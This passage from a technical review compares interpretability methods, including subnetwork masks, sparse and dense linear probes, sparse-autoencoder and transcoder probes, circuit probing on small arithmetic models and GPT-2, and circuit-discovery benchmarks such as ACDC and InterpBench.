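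However, the count only limits how much a mask can memorise. Parts of speech follow rules, so a few well-placed switches might combine existing parts of the model into a tagger that the full model never uses.

When the head is trained too, each of the 2⁷² masks can be paired with any head. By a standard result about linear classifiers, a head that reads 768 numbers can produce at most about 2⁷³⁰⁰ yes/no labellings of 200,000 words. Multiplying the two counts limits the whole probe to about 2⁷³⁷² labellings, which raises its maximum accuracy on coin-toss labels from 51% to 61%. Nearly all of that capacity comes from the head, so the 72-switch probe is effectively a linear probe with a small choice of vectors to read. With one switch per column, however, the mask has more than seven times the capacity of the head.

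A trained head can do little if the layers below it are random and nothing else can adapt. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes transformers with frozen random layers that solve four algorithmic tasks perfectly, including modular addition. But this generally requires training both the input vectors and the output layer. A subnetwork probe doesn't train the input vectors, but its mask gives it another way to change what reaches the head. In theory, even choosing the input text can be enough. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that with a suitable prompt, a random one-layer transformer can imitate a kernel estimator, a method that predicts by averaging known answers, weighting similar cases more heavily.

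### How far coarse masks help

One defense of subnetwork probes is that Cao and colleagues don't mask individual weights by default. Coarser masks do learn less, and having fewer switches is only part of the reason. Malach and colleagues also studied masks that can only remove whole neurons from a random network with one hidden layer. Given enough width, such a mask can do exactly what training only the output layer can do, so it can't efficiently imitate even a single neuron with arbitrary incoming weights. A mask over individual weights can.

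In a two-layer network, then, a coarse mask is roughly as powerful as a linear classifier on random features. This equivalence may not hold for BERT, which has many more layers, and where Cao and colleagues can choose different columns in each matrix. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) extends the existence result to convolutional networks and masks that remove whole groups of weights, if the random network is much larger. Coarse masks can therefore still build new functions, but they need a larger random network to do it.

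The BERT results are consistent with this. The column masks of Cao and colleagues score two to six points below fine-tuning, while the weight masks of Zhao and colleagues are within 0.1 points of it on part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition. Coarseness may not be the only reason for the difference, because the column masks were trained with a sparsity penalty and the weight masks were not.

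### How far the sparsity penalty helps

The penalty on open switches is a weaker safeguard, though it helps somewhat because there are fewer ways to keep a few weights than to keep half of them. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights, and they point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest at one half. But even if the search keeps only 1% of 42 million weights, specifying which ones takes about 3.4 million bits, more than enough to memorise the tags of 200,000 words.

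Widening the random network while holding the size of the subnetwork constant raised accuracy. A small subnetwork can therefore reflect a great deal of learning if it was selected from many weights.

How much the penalty restrains a mask also depends on the search method. In *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), continuous sparsification, NeuroSurgeon's deterministic method, found masks that kept at most 25% of a random network's weights and still let it classify 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A method with random switches, modelled on that of Zhou and colleagues, found no competitive masks when it had to remove more than half of the weights. So when a search under a strong penalty finds no good mask, a different search method may still find one.

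### What a reset model leaves out

The comparison with reset models is the best reply because it measures what the search builds in practice. Parsing scores drop sharply on the reset encoder, which shows that Cao and colleagues' search doesn't build a good parser out of random layers, regardless of what the theorems prove possible in larger networks.

But a mask might still build a parser out of trained layers that don't parse. Suppose a model has an attention head that copies information from the previous word, and a feature for the word "the", but nothing that represents nouns. A mask could remove whatever obscures the copied information, and the classification head could then label words that follow "the" as nouns. The same search would fail on a reset model, which has no such parts to combine. The gap between the two scores would be large even though the trained model never represented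 nouns.

Trained layers do seem to be much more useful than random ones for learning a task. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a system that includes frozen layers from the language model Gemma 4 31B learns copying, addition and a pattern task. When a random transformer of the same width replaces those layers, the system learns copying and addition less well and stays at chance on the pattern task for all 50,000 training steps. Gemma was trained on text, so its advantage on these tasks need not mean that it already performed them.

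The score on a reset model also depends on how the researcher draws the random weights. Ramanujan and colleagues trained masks over ResNet-50 with two kinds of random weights. Accuracy on ImageNet was 61.7% with normally distributed weights and 68.6% when all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. Otsuka and colleagues lowered the loss of their masked GPT-2 models by multiplying two of the random matrices in each attention step by about 2.8. Other ways of drawing the weights would therefore probably give a higher baseline than any single reset model does.

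A control task on the trained model would avoid both problems, but it measures memorisation rather than the assembly of a real rule from existing parts. Testing for such assembly requires a meaningful property that the trained model's task does not require it to compute. Researchers can choose such a property in small arithmetic models whose computation they already know.

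## Sparse neuron probes compared with dense linear probes

Unlike a mask, a sparse neuron probe can't assemble a new rule from the model's layers, but it leaves out most of the activations that a dense linear probe uses. To measure how much this lowers its score, a researcher can train both probes on the same activations and compare the results. Cao and colleagues did not run this test for subnetwork probes. The comparison is only fair if the researcher chooses a suitable penalty for each probe and doesn't use the test results to pick k, the number of neurons in the sparse probe.

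### Early results on tags and syntax

Dalvi and colleagues refitted their classifier on the top 10% or 20% of neurons in LSTM translation and language models. In the translation models, which have about 2,000 neurons, the top 20% scored 0.8 to 2.3 points below the full set on part-of-speech and semantic tags. In the language models, scores on these tags dropped by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Scores on morphological tags, which also record details such as a verb's tense and person, dropped by 3.5 to 7.4 points across both kinds of model.

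Both probes use the same activations. Dalvi and colleagues trained both with the same small penalties, which lowered the dense probe's accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.0% to 93.4%, so using fewer neurons may reduce accuracy slightly more than their comparison shows. In the translation models, for German parts of speech and English semantic tags, a probe on the top 20% of neurons was more accurate than a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. For French and English parts of speech, it was not.

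Durrani and colleagues added neurons to the probe, 1% of the model's neurons at a time, until its accuracy was within half a point of the dense probe's. They tested BERT, ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, and XLNet, a transformer of BERT's size with a different training objective. The hardest task was CCG tagging, in which each word's label describes how it combines grammatically with the words around it.

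| Task | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | Transformer ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG tags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Probes need more neurons for syntax than for tags, but the exact number depends on the stopping rule. When Durrani and colleagues used a looser limit, allowing accuracy to fall two points below the dense probe, they stopped at 698 neurons for BERT's CCG supertags. That probe scored 91.7% on the test data, 0.4 points below the dense probe, so 1,500 neurons were probably not necessary.

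The smaller probes also had much higher selectivity. Each cell shows selectivity with all neurons, then with the selected ones:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 14.5 → 31.7 | 23.5 → 31.8 | 22.7 → 37.3 | 19.8 → 38.5 |
| Semantic tags | 5.8 → 27.2 | 14.0 → 26.6 | 12.8 → 23.9 | 11.2 → 32.3 |
| Phrase boundaries | 16.3 → 29.2 | 22.8 → 28.4 | 24.4 → 31.0 | 18.1 → 26.2 |
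| CCG tags | 7.3 → 15.1 | 14.0 → 24.2 | 12.0 → 18.3 | 11.5 → 17.9 |

For BERT's part-of-speech tags, selecting 400 neurons lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on the random control tags from 82% to 64%, which seems like a large improvement.

However, the dense probe in this comparison is unusually large. It takes BERT's word vectors and all twelve layers as input, a total of 9,984 numbers, and has about 450,000 weights for 45 tags. An ordinary dense linear probe takes one layer of 768 numbers and has about 35,000 weights, only about twice the 18,000 of the 400-neuron probe. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity on ELMo by compressing one layer to ten numbers, without selecting any neurons. The higher selectivity in Durrani and colleagues' results may therefore come mostly from the probe's smaller size, and any other way of shrinking it might have worked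 as well.

The choice of penalties may also have put the dense probe at a disadvantage. Durrani and colleagues chose the pair with the highest value of

½ (accuracy with top 20% − accuracy with bottom 20%) − ½ (accuracy without penalty − accuracy with penalty)

The first half of this formula rewards penalties that give a clear ranking of neurons, even at some cost in accuracy.

The ranking matters more for some tasks than for others. When 20% of BERT's neurons were kept without refitting, the top neurons scored 90.2% on parts of speech and random ones scored 28.5%. On CCG tags, the scores were 75.1% and 71.1%. Nearly any fifth of BERT's neurons seems to be enough for CCG tags, which suggests that the information is spread widely and that identifying specific "CCG neurons" would mean little.

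### Sparse autoencoders against dense probes

In recent studies, researchers often apply sparse probes to learned features instead of neurons to try to avoid the effects of superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction in the list is called a latent, and researchers hope it represents a single concept.

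A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. The units in this layer are called features, and a sparse probe can take them as inputs just as it does neurons.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the most thorough comparison with dense probes. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence implies another. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, stored the activations at the last token of each, and trained two main kinds of probe:

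- The dense probe was a logistic regression on the whole activation vector, with a squared penalty.
- The SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on 16 or 128 latents, selected by difference of means from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

They also trained four other baselines, including an MLP probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They gave all methods the same activations and used validation data to choose the penalty strengths. The metric was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

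To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, they picked the one with the best validation score for each task and recorded its test score, once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

They used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which favours the dense probe. But they chose the SAEs and the values of k partly based on test scores, which favours the SAE probes. The result also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

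### The size of the loss

Kantamneni and colleagues published separate scores for 46 of the tasks, which can be used to estimate how much accuracy the sparse probe loses. The table compares probes that use only the last token with probes that use the whole text. The whole-text SAE probe takes each latent's highest activation in the text, while the whole-text dense probe learns how much weight to give each token. Both SAE probes use 128 latents.

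| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, whole text | Dense, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.867 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

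At the last token, a probe on 128 SAE latents scores on average about 0.015 lower in AUC than a dense probe. The average gap is small partly because both probes score close to 1 on many easy tasks. On paraphrases, where the probe has to compare two sentences, the gap is 0.068. The SAE probe beats the dense one on one of the 46 tasks.

The whole-text columns help explain why an earlier study reached a different conclusion. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes using each latent's highest activation over the whole text were slightly better than dense probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared such SAE probes with a dense probe on the last token, the SAE probes did better on about 20% of the tasks. This fell to about 9% when they also allowed a dense probe that uses the whole text, so much of the SAEs' apparent advantage came from using more tokens.

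These results don't show how much performance a probe would lose if it used 128 neurons instead of 128 latents. Some of the loss measured with latents may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of activations rather than from the small number of inputs.

### Harder conditions

A sparse probe might be expected to do better when data are scarce or unreliable, because it has fewer weights with which to fit accidents in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in four ways:

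- For scarce data, they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.
- For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- For distribution shift, they tested the probes on changed versions of eight tasks, for example after translating the texts into another language.

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of them. At the smallest training sizes, the selection procedure often picked an SAE probe, but this was because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

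One reason may be that a search over 131,000 latents, or thousands of neurons, is likely to find some that fit a few labels by chance. The dense probe doesn't have to select units, and its squared penalty limits how closely it can fit a small dataset.

The sparse probe at least made it easy to see why it failed under distribution shift. A single latent detected "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so it represented the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

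A result on mislabelled data seems to favour sparse probes but is harder to interpret. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent agreed with the models most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then the dense probe.

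But there are only two possible labels, so on the sentences whose labels were corrected, any classifier that agrees less with the original labels must agree more with the corrected ones. Even a poor classifier could do well on this measure. Over all the sentences, the three probes had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were originally right.

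### Neurons against transcoder features

If SAE latents don't beat dense probes, they might still be better inputs for a sparse probe than raw neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests the corresponding claim for transcoders on the same 113 tasks. In all eight models, neurons had the higher average AUC. (For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows the better of two transcoders.)

| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 |
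|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.909 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.906 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.886 | 0.859 |

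The same paper reports a second set of averages that is lower for k = 1, with gaps of 0.011 to 0.071, but neurons lead there too.

Neuron and transcoder activations are computed from the same MLP input, and the probes on both use an L1 penalty chosen on validation data and the same fixed values of k. Each neuron counts as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, because the two signs often go with different content. Even with this doubling, the transcoders usually have many more units to choose from.

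The scores are too high, though, because each task's score comes from the layer that did best on the test set. This helps both sides, so it probably doesn't explain the neurons' lead, but the scores can't be compared with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, who used one fixed layer. The comparison also doesn't include a dense linear probe, so it doesn't show how much worse a few neurons do than a dense probe.

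Transcoders may add so little partly because they relearn some of the neurons. At a layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, about 9% of one transcoder's features each closely match a single neuron in both input and output weights, and these features account for 64% of all feature activations. Replacing neurons with transcoder features therefore changes the probe's input less than the size of the transcoder suggests.

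The method for learning the features also seems to matter little for accuracy. *Beyond SAEs* introduces a form of sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of directions for each activation vector separately, whereas an SAE estimates the combination in one pass. On the 113 tasks, probes on one sparse-coding unit had an average AUC of 0.73 for Pythia-160M and 0.74 for GPT-2 small. Probes on five units averaged 0.78 and 0.79.

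The best of six kinds of SAE scored 0.73 and 0.75 on the two models with one latent, and 0.80 on both with five. The new method is meant to find the same features each time it is trained, and it does so without much loss in probe accuracy. This comparison also lacks a dense probe, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the sparse methods lose.

### High accuracy without a matching unit

Transcoder features beat neurons mostly on tasks that test whether a text ends in a certain two-word phrase, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds 1,500 such phrases. As in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, the negative examples contain only one of the two words. Neurons scored an average AUC of 0.988, which would normally suggest that the model has neurons for these phrases.

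A second test contradicts this. For each phrase, the researchers took the single unit that detected it best and found the passage of ordinary web text that activated that unit most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for practically none of the neurons. The neurons separated the phrase from the negative examples in the dataset but responded more strongly to other text.

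AUC can miss such differences even between two transcoders. For Qwen 3 4B, two transcoders trained differently had similar AUCs, but the best features of one matched their phrases in 21.7% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the other. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* concludes that sparse probing can show high accuracy even when the selected unit doesn't represent the concept.

The second test is strict because it uses only each neuron's strongest activation. A neuron may respond reliably to a phrase at a moderate level and more strongly to something else, and later layers could still use the moderate response. So the test shows that these neurons are not dedicated to the phrases, but not that the model lacks information about the phrases.

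Kantamneni and colleagues found a different problem in three tasks about the topic of news articles. A single latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on all three, apparently because it responded to text length. A dense probe can exploit the same shortcut, so the flaw is in the data rather than in sparse probing. But with a sparse probe, researchers may be tempted to mislabel the unit as a "news topic latent".

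### Choosing a probe

A sparse probe is better for finding particular neurons, for example to switch them off later. A dense probe spreads its weight over hundreds or thousands of neurons and gives no short list to test. The short list is most useful for narrow categories. In Dalvi and colleagues' translation models, a couple of neurons carried a quarter of the classifier's weight for names of months, while the same share for nouns, verbs and adjectives was spread over several dozen. The ten words that most activated one of the month neurons were nine months and "presidential", which shows that the neuron mostly detects months but also detects something else.

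Sparse probes are also easier to inspect, though dense probes often lead to the same discovery with more work. In a task that involved distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text, the best latent responded mainly to full stops. Kantamneni and colleagues then noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They found the same pattern with the dense probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it was most active.

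Automatic descriptions of latents make inspection faster, but they are sometimes wrong. For example, the best latent for recognising places in Italy, with an AUC of 0.989, had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A sparse probe is worth trying when labels are scarce, but the evidence doesn't favour it over a well-regularised dense probe. It makes most sense when the researcher already has a short list of candidate units from other data, and so needs the labels only to fit the weights. If the researcher must also use those labels to choose the units from thousands of candidates, much of the advantage of a small probe disappears.

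A dense probe is better when only the prediction matters, as in a system that monitors a model for harmful text. It was usually at least as accurate in these comparisons, and reading the whole text helped on several tasks. It is also better for properties that the model spreads over many neurons, such as CCG tags or whether a statement is false. Gurnee and colleagues needed about a thousand neurons for the latter.

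To study what a model encodes, it makes sense to train both kinds of probe and plot the sparse probe's accuracy against the number of neurons k, with the dense probe's accuracy as a reference line. If a probe on one neuron nearly matches the dense probe's accuracy, the property may have a dedicated neuron, and the next step is to check what else activates it. If accuracy is still rising at several hundred neurons, a list of the top ten would leave out most of what the dense probe uses.

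## Tests on models whose computation is known

Researchers know which variables an arithmetic task requires, so they can count a probe's false positives in small models trained on that task. A model that calculates (a² + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing a² + b by 113, needs a² but not b². If a probe finds b² as easily as a², its accuracy isn't evidence that the model computes what the probe finds. A mask can also select from trained parts in such a model, which it can't do in a reset model.

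### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, keep the subnetwork probe's mask over frozen weights but drop its trained head. They also confine the mask to one block, meaning a single attention step or a single MLP. They call the part of a block that computes a variable a circuit, and look for it as follows:

1. Choose a variable the model might compute, such as a², along with a block and a token position.
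2. Freeze the model and put one switch on each neuron (column) of the block's weight matrices.
3. Run inputs through the model and record the vector v that the masked block adds to the residual stream.
4. Train the switches so that inputs with the same value of the variable produce similar vectors, with an L₀ penalty on open switches.
5. Fix each switch as on or off, store one randomly chosen output vector for each value, and give every new input the value of the nearest stored vector.
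6. Return the block to the model with the selected neurons off and the others on, and see whether the model's answers get worse.

Step 4 uses the soft nearest neighbours loss. For each example i in a batch, it calculates

shareᵢ = Σ e^cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over examples j with the same value / Σ e^cos(vᵢ, vₖ) over all other examples k

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Training raises the average share. Suppose a batch has two singular and two plural subjects. If all the vectors are equally similar, each share is 1/3. If the similarity is 0.9 within a class and 0.1 between classes, it rises to 0.53. (The published formula has "cosine distance" in the exponents, which must mean similarity, because otherwise training would push each class apart.)

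The switches use continuous sparsification, which involves no random numbers and is also available in NeuroSurgeon. Step 5 has no trained parameters, whereas the linear probes in the same experiments have more than 14,000 weights.

The arithmetic models have one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers. Their input is a, b and a final token. They output the answer at the final token, and the probes are applied at that same position.

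### A variable the model doesn't need

A model trained to compute a² − b² could either subtract the two squares or multiply a + b by a − b. In the attention block, circuit probing found a² and b² with 99% accuracy, and a + b and a − b with 1%. Linear and non-linear probes agreed, with 100% accuracy for the squares and at most 1% for the sum and difference.

Two further tests support the finding that the model computes the squares. When trained further on a² alone, the model learned faster than a new model did, but when trained on a + b, it learned more slowly. Lepori and colleagues also transplanted part of the block's activations from one input to another. In 98% to 99% of cases, the answer changed as it should if the model uses the squares, compared with 1% for the sum and difference.

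No probe gave a false positive here, but the test was easy to pass because a probe would have to do modular addition itself to find a + b, on pairs of numbers it had not seen together. A probe could find b² more easily, since a square depends on only one number. If it can recognise b, it can look up b² in a table of 113 entries.

In the model trained on a² + b, where a lookup is possible, linear and non-linear probes both found b² with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, against a chance level that Lepori and colleagues put at 50%.

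Random guessing would score about 2%, because there are 57 possible squares. The 50% comes from pairs of numbers that share a square. Every square except 0 has such a pair. For example, 2 and 111 both give 4, because 111 is −2 modulo 113. If the block's output identifies b without grouping 2 with 111, the nearest stored vector gives the right square only when it comes from the same number, which is about half the time. A score of 54.9% therefore fits a block that carries b, as the task requires, but does little to square it.

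The same difference appears during training. The model learned from a third of all pairs and showed grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. Accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for 10,000 passes through the data and was nearly perfect by 17,500. Linear and non-linear probes found a² almost from the start, while circuit probing improved gradually and exceeded 90% before the 10,000th pass. The ordinary probes probably relied on a lookup here too, since the vector identifies a before the model has learned to square it. An estimate of when a model learns a skill could therefore be wrong by thousands of passes if it relies on an ordinary probe.

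The ablation in step 6 produced a false positive. Removing the neurons selected for b² ruined the model's accuracy, just as removing those for a² did. Lepori and colleagues reply that the neurons selected for b² never computed it, so the effect of removing them is hard to predict. This seems right, but it means ablation is informative only after the nearest-neighbour test has succeeded.

The effect of removing a circuit is harder to interpret when the circuit is large. In the a² − b² model, the circuits for a² and −b² each contained about 53% of the parameters, and removing either one reduced accuracy from 100% to below 1%. Removing any half of a block might do the same, and the results for this model don't include random masks of the same size for comparison.

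### One model with two tasks

Lepori and colleagues also trained a model on two tasks that share a variable. Each input contains a task token and three numbers, a, b and c. Task 1 needs a mod 29 and b mod 31, and task 2 needs a mod 29 and c mod 23. All three kinds of probe found the variables each task needs. Only the non-linear probe also found the variable that only the other task needs.

They then removed circuits to see whether the model computes its variables in separate places. For comparison, they used amnesic probing, which erases from the residual stream everything that a linear classifier could use to read a variable. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards:

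| Method | Variable removed | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing | Shared, found on task 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Circuit probing | Specific to task 1 | 3.2 | 28.1 |
| Circuit probing | Shared, found on task 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Circuit probing | Specific to task 2 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Amnesic probing | Shared, found on task 1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Amnesic probing | Specific to task 1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
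| Amnesic probing | Shared, found on task 2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Amnesic probing | Specific to task 2 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Removing the shared circuit ruins accuracy on both tasks, whichever task the researchers used to find it. Removing a task-specific circuit ruins accuracy on its own task but leaves some on the other. Amnesic probing ruins accuracy on both tasks in every case, so it doesn't distinguish shared circuits from task-specific ones.

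The separation is only partial, since accuracy on the other task still falls to 28.1% or 48%. It also varies between matrices. The two task-specific circuits overlapped almost completely in the attention block's output matrix but were mostly distinct in the matrix that prepares its inputs, so Lepori and colleagues removed neurons only from the second.

### The mask and the one-example classifier

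Circuit probing differs from a linear probe in both its mask and its classifier, and the classifier alone might explain the result on b². Circuit probing's classifier can't learn a lookup table, because a stored vector for b = 2 helps it classify b = 111 only if the block already gives the two numbers similar outputs.

As a control, Lepori and colleagues replaced the mask with a trained linear map to 113 numbers and kept the same loss and one-example test. This contrastive probe had low accuracy overall. It still separated relevant from irrelevant variables in the a² − b² and two-task models, but not in the a² + b model. They conclude that the loss function doesn't explain circuit probing's success.

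The control is weaker than it looks. An ordinary linear probe maps the same activations to 113 scores from which a² can be read perfectly, so a linear map close to the required one probably exists. The contrastive probe may have failed to find it because its loss is hard to optimise.

Two simpler controls would be more informative. The first is to apply the one-example test to the block without a mask, which would show directly what the mask adds. The second is to train a linear probe with all examples where b is 111 held out, then test it on those examples. A probe that reads a computed b² should get them right, but one that relies on a lookup table would have no entry for 111. This might remove the false positive without a mask.

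The result on b² is still direct evidence that a mask can fail to assemble a new variable even from trained parts, although it concerns one variable in one small model. In training, 2 and 111 had the same label, so the mask could have learned to group them. Specifying an arbitrary pairing of 112 numbers takes about 300 bits, and the mask has a few hundred switches, so its size alone doesn't rule this out, but the search didn't find a way to do it. Squaring modulo 113 may be especially hard to build by removing neurons, and a rule such as "words after 'the' are nouns" could be much easier.

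### Grammatical number in GPT-2

Lepori and colleagues then looked for circuits in GPT-2 that track whether a noun is singular or plural. A model needs this information for subject-verb agreement ("the keys to the cabinet are") and for reflexive pronouns ("the consultants injured themselves"). They trained each mask on 2,000 sentence beginnings with one distracting noun, such as "cabinet". Then they removed the circuit and checked whether, after a plural subject, the model still preferred "are" to "is", or "themselves" to "herself" or "himself". They also tested sentences with two distracting nouns, which they had not used to train the masks.

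In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit from the attention block of layer 6 caused the largest drop in accuracy for both kinds of agreement, including on the longer sentences. As a control, removing any of five random sets of the same number of neurons from outside the circuit did not hurt accuracy. The drop was therefore not due to the number of neurons removed, but the selected neurons may be more important in general, not just for agreement.

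The model's other predictions suggest that removing the circuit did fairly specific damage. Before the removal, GPT-2 Small's 15 most likely next words after "The surgeons behind the dancer" included "were", "are" and "have". Afterwards, "are" and "have" were no longer in the top 15, "were" had fallen to the bottom and "is" had appeared, while punctuation and words such as "who" remained. The circuits for verbs and for reflexive pronouns hardly overlapped, although both were in the same block.

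Only the ablation singled out a single block, in layer 6. Linear probes could recover the noun's number from early layers onwards, and circuit probing succeeded in most attention blocks.

In GPT-2 Medium, the method found a circuit for reflexive pronouns in the attention block of layer 7, but none for subject-verb agreement. No single removal reduced accuracy much, though removals at layers 7 and 18 caused small drops. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may perform the same computation, which a method that masks one block at a time would miss. They warn that circuit probing can't show that a model does not compute something.

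### Recovering documented circuits

Researchers have worked out by hand which components are involved in a few behaviours of small language models. Comparing a mask with these known circuits tests whether it finds the right parts of a model. Conmy and colleagues ran this test on their version of the subnetwork probe, which has no head and is trained to reproduce the full model's predictions.

They also changed what a closed switch does. The mask covers the outputs of attention heads and MLPs instead of weights, and each masked output becomes

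z · a(x) + (1 − z) · a(x′)

where x is the original text and x′ is a corrupted version that doesn't call for the same answer. For "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the corrupted text replaces 17 with 01, so every larger ending is possible. A closed switch thus substitutes a value the component really produces on other text. Zero, which the original probe uses, may be a value it never produces.

Conmy and colleagues compared the mask with their own method, ACDC, which works backwards from the output. ACDC removes each connection in turn and restores it if the predictions change by more than a set threshold. They scored each method by its AUC for separating connections in the documented circuit from all others.

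| Task | ACDC, corrupted | Mask, corrupted | ACDC, zeros | Mask, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names in Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.428 |
| A later year | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.163 |
| Who received the object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.486 |
| Compiled: proportions | 0.679 | 0.525 | 1.000 | 0.829 |
| Compiled: reversing a list | 0.200 | 0.193 | 1.000 | 0.801 |

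The bottom two models come from Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into a transformer's weights, so their computation really is known.

When the mask replaces components' activations with those from corrupted text, it recovers the three language-model circuits fairly well, though always a little less well than ACDC. When it sets components to zero, it is a poor guide to these circuits, with an AUC below 0.5 on all three. These scores need not mean that the mask is worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues drew their curves pessimistically between the measured points.

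The ranking also depends on the training objective. When both methods optimised each task's own measure instead of matching all the predictions, the mask scored 0.812 on years, against 0.461 for ACDC, and 0.707 on who received the object, against 0.589 for ACDC.

The documented circuits are imperfect too. The one for "who received the object" has 1,041 connections, and Conmy and colleagues expect such circuits to include unnecessary connections and omit important ones. Even in a model compiled from a known program, the correct circuit can depend on what values closed switches supply. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a connection in the proportions model that carries only word positions. The paper counts this connection as part of the circuit when closed switches supply zero, but not when they supply values from other text, because those values contain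 the same positions.

Conmy and colleagues found two weaknesses of masks. On a task that involves continuing a repeated phrase, masks with zeros could bring even a network with shuffled weights closer to the trained model's predictions, and masks with corrupted text could do so to some extent. This makes the masks' flatter results on other shuffled models less reassuring. They also built a tiny model in which either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output. The mask kept only one of the heads, along with several parts that did nothing. The sparsity penalty encourages dropping one head, because a second head adds to the penalty without improving the output. ACDC also kept only one head.

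### Benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

Most weights in compiled models are zero, unlike those in ordinary models. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary small transformers to follow known programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and required the model's output to change exactly as the program's would. They also penalised any effect from components outside the intended circuit.

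On 16 such models, ACDC clearly outperformed masks over components (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score for these masks about 74% of the time (effect size 0.742). Masks over connections did better. Gupta and colleagues rank them a close third, statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients at several points between the original and corrupted input. The models had very small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, and this may have put masks at a disadvantage.

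Masks over connections also did well in ordinary language models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that such masks matched hand-documented components slightly better than ACDC did on the "who received the object" task and slightly worse on the years task, but reproduced the model's behaviour more closely on all four tasks tested. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) masks weights as well as connections, and reports that its circuits still reproduce the model's behaviour at sparsity levels where other methods' circuits no longer do.

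The most widely used comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer a circuit C recovers:

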